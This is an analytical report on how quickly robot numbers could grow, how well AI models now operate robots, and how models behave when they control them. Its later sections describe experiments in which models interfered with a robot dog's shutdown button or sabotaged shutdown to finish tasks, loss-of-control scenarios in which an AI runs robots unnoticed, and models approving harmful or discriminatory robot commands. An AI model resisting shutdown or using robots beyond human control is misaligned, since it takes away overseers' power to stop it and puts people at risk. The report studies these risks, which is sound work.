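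Growth could also speed up, because robots tend to become cheaper as companies make more of them. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, so ten doublings would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings, and the first three lasted a year each, the next three would last half a year each, and so on. An unlimited number of doublings would then fit within six years, which is physically impossible, so some limit has to end the acceleration. Forethought suggests a limit of days or weeks per doubling, based on how fast fruit flies and other animals with brains can breed.

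### Binder's input-output estimate

Even if a robot earns enough to pay for a replacement, the replacement can't be built without steel, motors and factory space. Binder's August 2026 estimate accounts for this by tracking what each industry physically needs from the others. It uses an input-output table, which records what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining needed to produce aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of America's steel needs in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

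Binder uses 2017 American data on about 400 industries and records of the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The mathematician John von Neumann devised a way to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

The idea is easiest to see with a single product. Imagine an economy of 100 machines that make 90 new machines a year. It uses up 20 of these as parts and needs 10 to replace machines that wear out. The remaining 60 are additions, so the economy grows by 60% in a year. A real economy has many products, and a shortage of steel would hold up machinery however many motors were available. Von Neumann's method therefore looks for the mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate without any of them running short. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind Binder's article, the condition is, in simplified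 form:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists each industry's output. *A* gives the goods used up in production, *D* the goods needed to replace worn-out capital, and *B* the capital each industry needs per unit of annual output. The maximum growth rate is the largest *g* that satisfies the equation with no industry's output below zero. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by *g*.

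The table below gives the results if all factories ran day and night, as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance. Each row adds one cost to those already included in the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Growth rate *g* (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Costlier minerals and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 |
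| Delays in building and delivery | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The yearly doubling therefore depends on the economy reinvesting nearly everything it produces. If people consumed a substantial share, each doubling would take about two years. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to keep reinvestment high.

Even two years would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes, and most investment replaces old equipment. Extra factories would be of little use without more workers. Robots would remove that limit, and the economy could shift towards making what growth requires. Machinery would rise from about 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. Robots would be only 1.4% of output, so their price would have little effect on the result.

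The calculation assumes that no technology improves beyond what is needed to automate labour. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets industries change their methods to suit robot workers, for instance by leaving out offices and building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Some older methods also become attractive again. A steel mill from 1947, for example, needed more workers but less machinery than a modern one. These changes reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months, though several of the adjustments are rough guesses.

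The model depends on the assumption that AI can already do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such an AI could also operate robots, because doing every remote job requires skills such as spatial reasoning and real-time control. He thinks current systems are not close to this. If AI instead masters office work years before it can reliably use hand tools, the model would not apply until the robots caught up.

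### A slow start

The economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to begin doubling every year as soon as such an AI appears. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change industry by industry while keeping people's consumption at its current level. It measures the economy's size by the output of electricity and other utilities, since everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. In the model, this output doubles in about four years and again in roughly another two.

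The number of robots rises much faster at first, from almost none to more than 20 million by about the fourth year. Existing car factories and parts makers can supply the first robots by switching to a new product. Binder compares this early increase with Denain and Rivière's ranges for 2030 and concludes that it is "not manifestly insane". The comparison supports only the first few years, because Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build robots.

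The model also describes the best possible path, because it assumes a planner who always directs investment to the right industry. Real investors would make mistakes, wait for one another and build too much of some things. On the other hand, companies might have built many of the necessary factories before AI reached the required level.

### From 75,000 robots to 30 million

Counterpoint's count of humanoids for 2025 and Smart Analytics Global's forecast for 2026 add up to about 75,000. If all of them still work at the end of 2026, the total would have to grow 400-fold, or double about 8.6 times, to reach 30 million. That is comparable to the tens of millions of people who Cotra guesses sustain today's AI systems.

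| Doubling time | Basis | Years to reach 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoid shipments in the year to mid-2026 | 4 |
| 1 year | Estimates for a fully automated economy | 9 |
| 16 months | Shipment forecast for 2026 to 2030 | 12 |
| 6 years | Latest doubling of all robots | 52 |

These are illustrations, since nobody expects any of the rates to stay constant for so long. The first and third rows also apply the growth rate of annual shipments to the number of robots in use. Binder's transition reaches tens of millions of robots sooner than the second row because it begins by diverting existing factories.

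How long growth lasts matters more than small differences in its rate. Zaccone and colleagues calculate that the number of humanoids would have to grow by 73.5% every year from 2025 to 2050 to match the number of people. Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies growth of about 70% a year, but only for four years.

Some guesses are much faster than any of these rates. One reader, commenting on Todd's article *How quickly could robots scale up?*, suggested that production could reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of the arrival of superintelligent AI. Starting from 60,000 a year, production would have to double every 26 days, but the fastest large factories take about six months to build.

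### Why a robot is not a worker

How many people's work 30 million robots could do depends on their speed and working hours. If each robot works *h* hours a year at a fraction *s* of a person's speed, and a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, then *N* robots do the work of *N* × *s* × *h* ÷ 2,000 full-time employees. Thirty million robots that matched a person's speed and worked 8,000 hours a year would do the work of 120 million people. At a quarter of that speed and 4,000 hours a year, they would do the work of 15 million.

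Current robots are closer to the second case or worse. Roland Berger gives a running time of two to eight hours per battery charge. The formula also assumes that the robots can do the job at all.

The forecasts also differ in which machines they count. Zaccone and colleagues include only general-purpose humanoids, while Forethought's six-year doubling covers robots of every kind. In Binder's automated economy, machines other than humanoids do much of the work. AI systems could therefore come to need far fewer people while humanoids are still rare, which a threat model based on humanoid numbers would miss.

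### Wear and scarce parts

Robots that wear out quickly could spend their whole working lives making their own replacements. Zaccone and colleagues model this with a ratio, in its simplest form *P* = *r* ÷ *δ*, where *r* is the number of new robots that each working robot helps to produce per year across an entire robot-run industry, and *δ* is the share of robots that retire each year. The robot population can sustain its own growth only if *P* is greater than 1. Each robot must therefore contribute more than a tenth of a new robot per year if robots last ten years, and more than one if they last a single year. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands currently last less than a year in heavy use.

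In Binder's model, making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 years at today's hours of factory use. Robots that lasted a tenth as long would raise costs by no more than that, so replacing them would lengthen the doubling time to at most 2.1 years, provided they worked reliably until they failed. This estimate does not cover robots that break expensive equipment or stop a production line.

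Scarce parts are harder to dismiss, because a shortage of one component can go unnoticed in a table that groups production into 400 industries. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, since their factories are complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital required and that companies could make up for long delays by expanding production more. He acknowledged that he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a larger sector. Reducers could be another example, since Denain and Rivière found the supply problem with reducers only by listing a robot's parts one by one.

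Raw materials are less of an obstacle in Binder's calculations. Mining makes up about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

### Tasks left to people

The economists Jones and Tonetti reach a very different conclusion about growth. In their model, people still do some tasks, called "weak links", that improve only slowly, and doing more of the automated tasks cannot make up for this slow improvement. Automation makes output only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would otherwise have been. These figures come from an early draft that used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly automation proceeds, which the economists themselves consider the weak point of their analysis.

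Binder replies that a few leftover tasks would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects AI to have learned the remaining task by then, after a little over four doublings. His argument is strongest when the leftover work is easy to learn. If the work is repairing the machines that make advanced chips, most of the freed workers could not help for years.

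The two models differ mainly in their forecasts of how much AI will automate. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation will not happen, but says this is a claim about technology rather than economics.

### Adoption, regulation and demand

Technologies often take years to spread after they first work, as Cotra and Lee discussed for self-driving taxis. Binder thinks slow adoption would only delay the explosion. Nobody knows whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference to his forecast. But those years could matter a lot to people trying to keep control of the robots, who might need them to test stop commands and write rules.

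Regulation could also slow growth, but Binder doubts that it would stop growth. If one American state banned the robots, companies could build in a neighbouring one, and a country that gave them up would fall behind its rivals. According to Roland Berger, trade restrictions already force makers to pay two to three times as much for critical components, and international safety standards for humanoids are at least two to three years away. Binder's results suggest that higher prices alone would not slow a fully automated economy much. A ban on operating the robots without a licence would have more effect, if governments could agree on one and enforce it.

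Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all the products. Companies make things to meet demand, so as long as people remain in control, growth should depend on how fast demand rises. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for three or four doublings. Another reader replied that governments might keep building beyond that point for an arms race. An AI system that had taken control of the factories would not need customers to keep expanding production.

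## Tests of AI models operating robots

Binder's growth model assumes AI that can do any human job, including manual ones. Tests of AI models on robots give some idea of how far away such AI is. In a loss-of-control scenario, an AI would need to get an unfamiliar robot working, move around a building, handle objects and work for hours without help. Researchers have tested some of these abilities much more than others, and scores rose so quickly in 2026 that results from the summer are already out of date.

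### Language models controlling a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested language models on ten household and light industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1 with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in scenes with a new room, lighting, layout and task details. A full success earned 100 points, and partial progress earned fewer.

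| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 40 attempts at four tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought to the robot, and walking the robot to its goal without moving a package. Every other model also succeeded in every attempt at the walking task. Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six tasks, for a total of 61 successes.

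No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack. Cloth changes shape when a robot grips it, and a dishwasher leaves little room for a hand. Much maintenance work has the same difficulties, since cables bend and cabinets are cramped.

The simulated robot also does not overheat, wear out its gears or break objects it drops, and software can only approximate friction and the way cloth folds. The scores may therefore be higher than the same models would get on a real G1. On some tasks they could be lower, if the simulator makes objects more slippery than they really are.

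### What has changed since 2025

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) provides an early baseline. Eight employees with little robotics experience tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls, in one team of four that could use Claude and another that could not. On the tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Connecting a laptop to the dog was one of the hardest parts, and the team without Claude needed a hint from the organisers. With only two teams and one day of work, the experiment was too small to measure the advantage precisely. Claude Opus 4.1, the model the team used, could not do the tasks alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the dog.

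Anthropic repeated much of the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that the model completed four tasks in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds. The same tasks had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361 minutes. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 could position the robot dog behind the ball but could not control the ball well enough to push it back to the starting point.

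For threat models, the connection tasks matter more than the tasks involving the ball. An AI agent with legitimate access to a robot it has never used may now need only minutes to start operating it, whereas a group of capable people needed hours. The experiment did not involve getting past any security, so it does not show how easily an AI could take over someone else's robot.

Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, had language models direct a robot vacuum in an office through tasks related to delivering butter. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. The vacuum's own software handled the driving, so the models mostly failed at planning and at understanding the space around them.

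Those weaknesses were still obvious in the summer of 2026. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) asked several models to walk a real robot dog once around an office's corridors, and all of them failed. Some could not tell when they had reached a turning. In another test, Grok 4.1 Fast saw its target reflected in a glass door and walked the robot towards the glass until somebody stopped it. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 walked the dog into a small bin and dragged the bin for a couple of metres.

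The perfect walking scores in the November simulation are an improvement on this, but walking to a goal in one scene is probably easier than navigating a whole floor. An AI using a robot to reach a particular switch in a large building would need the second skill, unless it had a map and a reliable way to track the robot's position. Berman and colleagues found that even a simple compass reading improved every model's navigation.

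### Why it matters that general models can do this

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces how language models took over more of the work of operating robots. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to list steps, such as fetching a rag to clean up a spill, and relied on other software to move the robot. In 2023, Google researchers trained a model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, the first vision-language-action model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can specify the positions a robot's gripper should move to. It briefly led the RoboDojo benchmark, ahead of models built for robots.

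A specialised robot model is useful mainly to people who have obtained it and own a suitable robot, but a general model already has a very large number of customers, any of whom can connect it to a machine. Goemans and colleagues warned about this embodiment gain. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, argues that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot, much as they can already use any digital tool.

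It is less clear whether this skill is still a side effect of general training. Ilie and colleagues wrote in June that Claude's progress had not come from a concerted effort to improve its robotics. By November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) had found signs that developers were training models for robots. Playground, which sells evaluations of robot models, compared 21 language models and found that those with better coding scores usually controlled robots better. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted, on an index where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival.

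Playground says that special training probably explains the gap, but that public results cannot establish the cause. The cause affects how much warning developers would have that a model can operate robots. A company that trains a model to operate robots knows to test it on them before release. If the ability appears without special training, a company could release the model without testing for it.

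How well general models operate robots also depends heavily on the software between them and the robot. In Berman and colleagues' tests, no model could make a simulated G1 stand up from the floor, either by commanding its joints or by writing a program. In a separate test with a robot arm, models controlling the arm's movements directly completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks, but did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do with a competent controller. Suitable walking controllers are already widely available for commercial robot dogs.

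### Speed and cost

A model that has to compute an answer before each movement is often too slow to control a moving body. In the Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a 30-second run of simulated movement required 250 calls to the model, which averaged almost 40 seconds each and took about 2 hours 46 minutes in total. The team paused the simulation during each call, which is impossible with a real robot in mid-step.

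Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot requires about 83 commands a second. The models they tested could produce one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. A separate balance controller solves that problem, but it does not help the larger model respond to a person who suddenly steps in front of the robot.

Extra time often improves results in simulation, where a model can easily keep trying. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports record scores for the model on 12 benchmarks when it could study demonstrations and take many more steps than usual. The researchers then tested it on eight real robot set-ups and found that giving it more time was not a practical way to make it reliable, and that demonstrations were expensive to collect. They conclude that the model has become competent but is not yet practical.

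According to Playground, the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in a RoboDojo test on real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model usage fees. These figures appear to include failed attempts, so a single attempt would take about three minutes and cost about $12. The $115 would pay for nearly six hours of work by the manual worker in Forethought's calculation, who earns $40,000 a year, or about $20 an hour.

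Playground calculates that if progress continued for another year at its pace since September, the best model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks, at three minutes and $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. The faster forecast could easily be wrong because it extrapolates from less than three months of progress, much of which came from two models released within about a week of each other. Even completing a quarter of the tasks would be a large improvement on today's results.

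Slowness limits some parts of a loss-of-control scenario more than others. A robot that pauses for several seconds before each movement would be bad at stopping a person from reaching a power switch. It might still be able to replace a part in an empty building at night, as long as nobody noticed and its battery lasted.

### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for robots, in November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids moved loose metal brackets from bins into the right containers. One Gemini model tracked the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled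 the robots' arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time.

This is better evidence than a simulation because the robots handled real parts in working factories. But it was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the task took or how fast the production line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The number of attempts matters because two failures in 50 and 40 failures in 1,000 both give a 96% success rate, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to more than 99% in the first case and would probably be between 95% and 97% in the second. Nobody outside the project can compare the robots with the people who normally do this job without knowing the speed of the line.

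A robot's success rate also depends on whether it is measured per step or per job. If the robot has a 96% chance of placing each bracket correctly and the errors are independent, it will fill a container of ten without a mistake about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). To finish a 20-step job 95% of the time, a robot would need to succeed at each step more than 99.7% of the time, unless it could notice and correct its own mistakes. A nearby worker can easily deal with a misplaced bracket, but an AI system that no longer had people to help it would need other robots to do so.

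Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training greatly improved the model and that its performance fell only slightly on the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). Cardenas has an interest in the robot's success, but his remark also shows that the robots needed extra training for the factory job. An AI that had to maintain many kinds of equipment would need to collect data and train for each new task, or use a model that generalises better.

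Google's smaller On-Device 2 model typically needs fewer than 200 examples to control a new two-armed robot, according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. An AI system with access to different kinds of robots might therefore be able to use many of them without long training for each.

### Whether hands or software are the limit

Brooks argues that robots will not become dexterous without touch sensors and the data those sensors would provide. Google's results with five-fingered hands give this argument some support. The table shows success rates for Gemini Robotics 2, released in July, from Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

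| Task | Robot hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | Five fingers | 32% |
| Precise insertion | Two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Packing assorted tools into a kit | Two-fingered gripper | 78.9% |
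| General picking and placing | Two-fingered gripper | 74.2% |

The table shows that hands built to resemble human ones were unreliable at jobs most people find easy. It does not prove that grippers are better, because the two designs did different tasks. Unscrewing a bulb went much better than screwing one in, probably because the robot has to line up the thread only when fitting a bulb. Maintenance requires both, and if the two rates applied independently, a robot would replace a bulb successfully only about a third of the time.

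Other evidence suggests that robots need less touch sensing than Brooks thinks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the inventor of a set of difficult household challenges says he "wildly underestimated" simple robot hands guided only by cameras. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. The company Physical Intelligence did both tasks without them, by training on more demonstrations.

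Changing the software while keeping the robot the same is a good way to separate the two explanations. The robotics company XDOF has come close to this with a test that repeats each of 16 tasks 30 times on real two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra in 41.2% two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts, and also tied a knot in a rope, so the robot's body was already good enough for those tasks.

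Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved by similar amounts on some tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model's success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The earlier version scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, so the 0% must come from a different version of the task or a different robot. Small changes in a test can evidently change the result a lot.

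These results count against the strongest version of Brooks's view, that better software can do little until robots have a sense of touch. They do not show how much better software could achieve with existing hands. The Galbot Team found that GPT-6 Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers when moving an object within a robot's hand, the kind of skill where touch helps people most.

Brooks has also said that "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way" (quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*). That claim is now hard to defend, since language models hold the top two places in Playground's index. But these models also learn from images and write code, so their success may have little to do with language itself.

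### New surroundings and longer tasks

An AI that depended on robots would often face jobs it had not been trained to do. Berman and colleagues tested this by giving MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, three new tasks in familiar kitchen scenes. MolmoAct could not complete any of them alone. Several pairings with a general model that could correct or replace its movements did better, but only the one with Claude Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. On familiar tasks, supervision made MolmoAct perform worse, because the general models overrode movements that would have worked.

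The Galbot Team also combined GPT-6 Astra with trained robot controllers. The system completed 38.7% of the household tasks the team tried in RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark for robots that move around and handle objects. A robot working unsupervised in an unfamiliar kitchen, let alone a power station, would need a far higher success rate.

Most endurance tests have lasted minutes. Parada reported in July that Google's planning model could handle sequences of several minutes and hundreds of decisions, but said its robots still needed to move faster. In a simulation by Berman and colleagues, two of the best models could not plan a robot dog's route through a long course even after 20 practice runs, though one had learned a shorter course after a single example. The Mercedes-Benz trial may have lasted much longer, but its published success rate does not show how many hours the robots worked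 between interventions.

An eight-hour shift has time for 96 five-minute tasks. A robot with a 99% chance of completing each task without getting stuck would have about a 38% chance of doing so for all 96. People would get a few calls for help from it each week.

### Maintenance of data centres and power plants

Replacing a failed part in a server cabinet involves several of the skills in these tests, but none of the tests covers the whole job.

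| Part of the job | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the cabinet | Artificial Analysis' walking task | All models succeeded every time, in simulation |
| Removing the old part | Unscrewing a bulb (Gemini Robotics 2) | 92% |
| Fitting the new part | Precise insertion with a gripper (Gemini Robotics 2) | 89.6% |
| Handling cables | Tying a rope (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Some successes |
| Lifting out a heavy unit | None of these tests | No result |
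| Finding the fault and checking the repair | None of these tests | No result |

The results come from different models and robots, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful success rate for the whole job. A language model might be good at finding the fault, since much of that work is reading logs and manuals. The physical steps would be harder than the tasks in the closest tests, partly because a slightly misaligned part can damage a connector.

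Power plant maintenance includes replacing large valves, opening turbines and working near high voltages, often with cranes and several people. Tests in which robots sort brackets and water plants provide very little evidence about whether they could do this work. Swapping small parts in a data centre designed for robots would be much closer to what the tests have already shown, and an AI company could try it openly to save money.

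## Experiments on how AI models behave when they control a robot

A model that operates a robot well threatens human control only if it sometimes acts against the people in charge of it, or obeys somebody who wants to cause harm. Researchers have studied these behaviors much less than skill at operating robots. Many of their experiments use simulated robots or ask a model what a robot should do, so there is little evidence from real machines.

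### A robot dog and its shutdown button

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, published by Palisade Research in February 2026, describes the main experiment with a real robot. A language model had to patrol a room by issuing movement commands to a robot dog. The model could see a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" through the robot's camera. Pressing the button stopped the robot only at its next action, so a model that saw somebody press it still had a chance to interfere.

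The model took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Palisade Research found that the model still interfered in 2 of 100 simulated trials when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| Trials | Model interfered | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
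| Simulation | 52 of 100 | 42% to 62% |
| Simulation, with an instruction to allow shutdown | 2 of 100 | 0.2% to 7% |

Ten trials are enough to establish that a model can do this on a real robot, but too few to establish how often it would. They also don't show that the model behaved better in the real world than in simulation, because if the true rate were 52% in both, ten trials would produce three or fewer cases about 14% of the time. These ranges apply only to this set-up, and a different task or room could give a different rate.

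The explicit instruction greatly reduced interference, but even a 2% rate would matter in a large fleet. If 1,000 robots received a stop command in similar circumstances, about 20 would interfere. Short physical tests would probably miss the problem, since ten trials at that rate would produce no cases about 82% of the time.

The robot's body played a small part in the result. In Palisade's example, the model interfered through software, not by using the robot to keep a person away from the button. The camera mattered because it let the model see that somebody had pressed the button, whereas a model on a server usually can't see anyone walking towards the power supply.

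### Three explanations for shutdown resistance

Palisade first reported this behaviour in models that had no robot. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A much stronger instruction, which put shutdown above everything else, reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

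News outlets differed on how Palisade explained why the models resisted shutdown. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported a claim that models may be developing a "survival drive". Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks* reported that Palisade blamed the models' efforts to finish their task no matter what. The 2026 paper's title refers to "incomplete tasks", which fits the second account better.

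Researchers at Google DeepMind blamed unclear instructions. When a model is told both to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown, it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions.

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
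|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task | 100% |

The first row shows that Gemini complied immediately in 7% of runs, but the other 93% were not all sabotage, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early. In every run that Gemini failed after the ordinary instruction to allow shutdown, it mentioned needing to finish the task or avoid losing its progress in its written reasoning. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each.

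A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, repeated part of this work on o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 runs with DeepMind's. Palisade had measured 23.4% for the same model and instructions, which is reasonably close to 15% given the small sample.

The evidence for self-preservation is weaker. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, a 2025 preprint by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, found that resistance depended partly on how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation. But in DeepMind's test, none of the three models resisted more when it learned that a newer one would replace it, as a model with a strong wish to survive should have. The DeepMind researchers accept that the models could still have a mild preference for survival and that resistance might return in a modified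 test. They see the results more as evidence of a risk of accidents than of models pursuing their own aims.

In the comments on DeepMind's post, one reader argued that the task-based explanation is itself worrying, because an AI that realizes it cannot finish a job if it is switched off has a reason to resist shutdown during almost any job. Clear instructions may outweigh that reason without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful step that would help with a task. Another commenter replied that resisting shutdown to finish one particular task is much narrower than a general tendency to seek survival, and that the experiment gives no evidence of that general tendency.

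The narrow version is still a problem for robots, because people usually press an emergency stop while a robot is in the middle of a task, when stopping conflicts with finishing it. Gemini's perfect compliance after finishing its work is therefore less reassuring than its perfect compliance under clear instructions.

Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. A robot maker would naturally put its safety rules in the system prompt, because it cannot rely on every customer to repeat them.

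Thorstad argues that the software experiments provide little evidence about catastrophic risk because they used one task in which resisting shutdown did no significant harm, clearer instructions reduced the resistance, and most of it came from Grok 4. The last point understates the other models' resistance, since o4-mini's 23.4% rate came from runs in which the system prompt told it to allow shutdown. His first point also applies to the robot dog experiment, because a model that resists shutdown to continue a patrol might behave quite differently if staying on would injure somebody.

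### Harmful and discriminatory instructions

A robot that always obeys its owner can still do harm. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested how models would direct robots that knew personal details about the people around them. The researchers, from King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham, gave 16 tasks to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, such as judging how far to stand from someone or whom to rescue first. They used the method of the robot planner SayCan, in which a robot picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability after an instruction. They changed only the description of the person and compared the probabilities.

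Mistral assigned a probability of at least 70% to rating Palestinian, Muslim and Middle Eastern people as high security risks. It also chose "disgust" as the robot's facial expression when meeting Iraqi, Christian, Muslim or Jewish people. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers less often, but gave them with high confidence. It rated blind and paralysed people as untrustworthy partners for factory work. As with shutdown, a small change of wording could reverse the result. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room when the occupant was a "gypsy", a word many Romani people consider a slur, but not when the occupant was "Romani".

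King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked models about instructions involving violence, abuse or crime. Every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several called it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife or photograph someone in a shower without consent. A model that called an act feasible may have been judging only whether a robot could do it, rather than approving it.

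The models made these judgements in text, so the study does not show how often a robot would have carried out the acts. The models are also old. The testing company Promptfoo lists GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B, Gemini, Copilot and Llama 2 as affected, and the developers of these models have since released far more capable ones.

Several tests have put AI models in control of simulated robots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test with 450 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, where AI agents refused only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE, a 2025 test with 8,100 hazardous instructions, even models that were good at perceiving their surroundings almost never refused, so better cameras would not fix the problem. In a third test, IS-Bench, prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer but reduced the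 number of tasks they completed, which gives companies a commercial reason not to use such prompts.

### Whether chatbot safeguards carry over to robots

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as for a bomb recipe, no matter who asks. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran et al., 2026) argues that robots need safeguards that take account of the situation. In an article republished by the Oxford Martin School, co-author Fazl Barez gives the example of a robot pouring boiling water from a kettle. The movement is the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a filter that checks only the instruction would not detect the danger.

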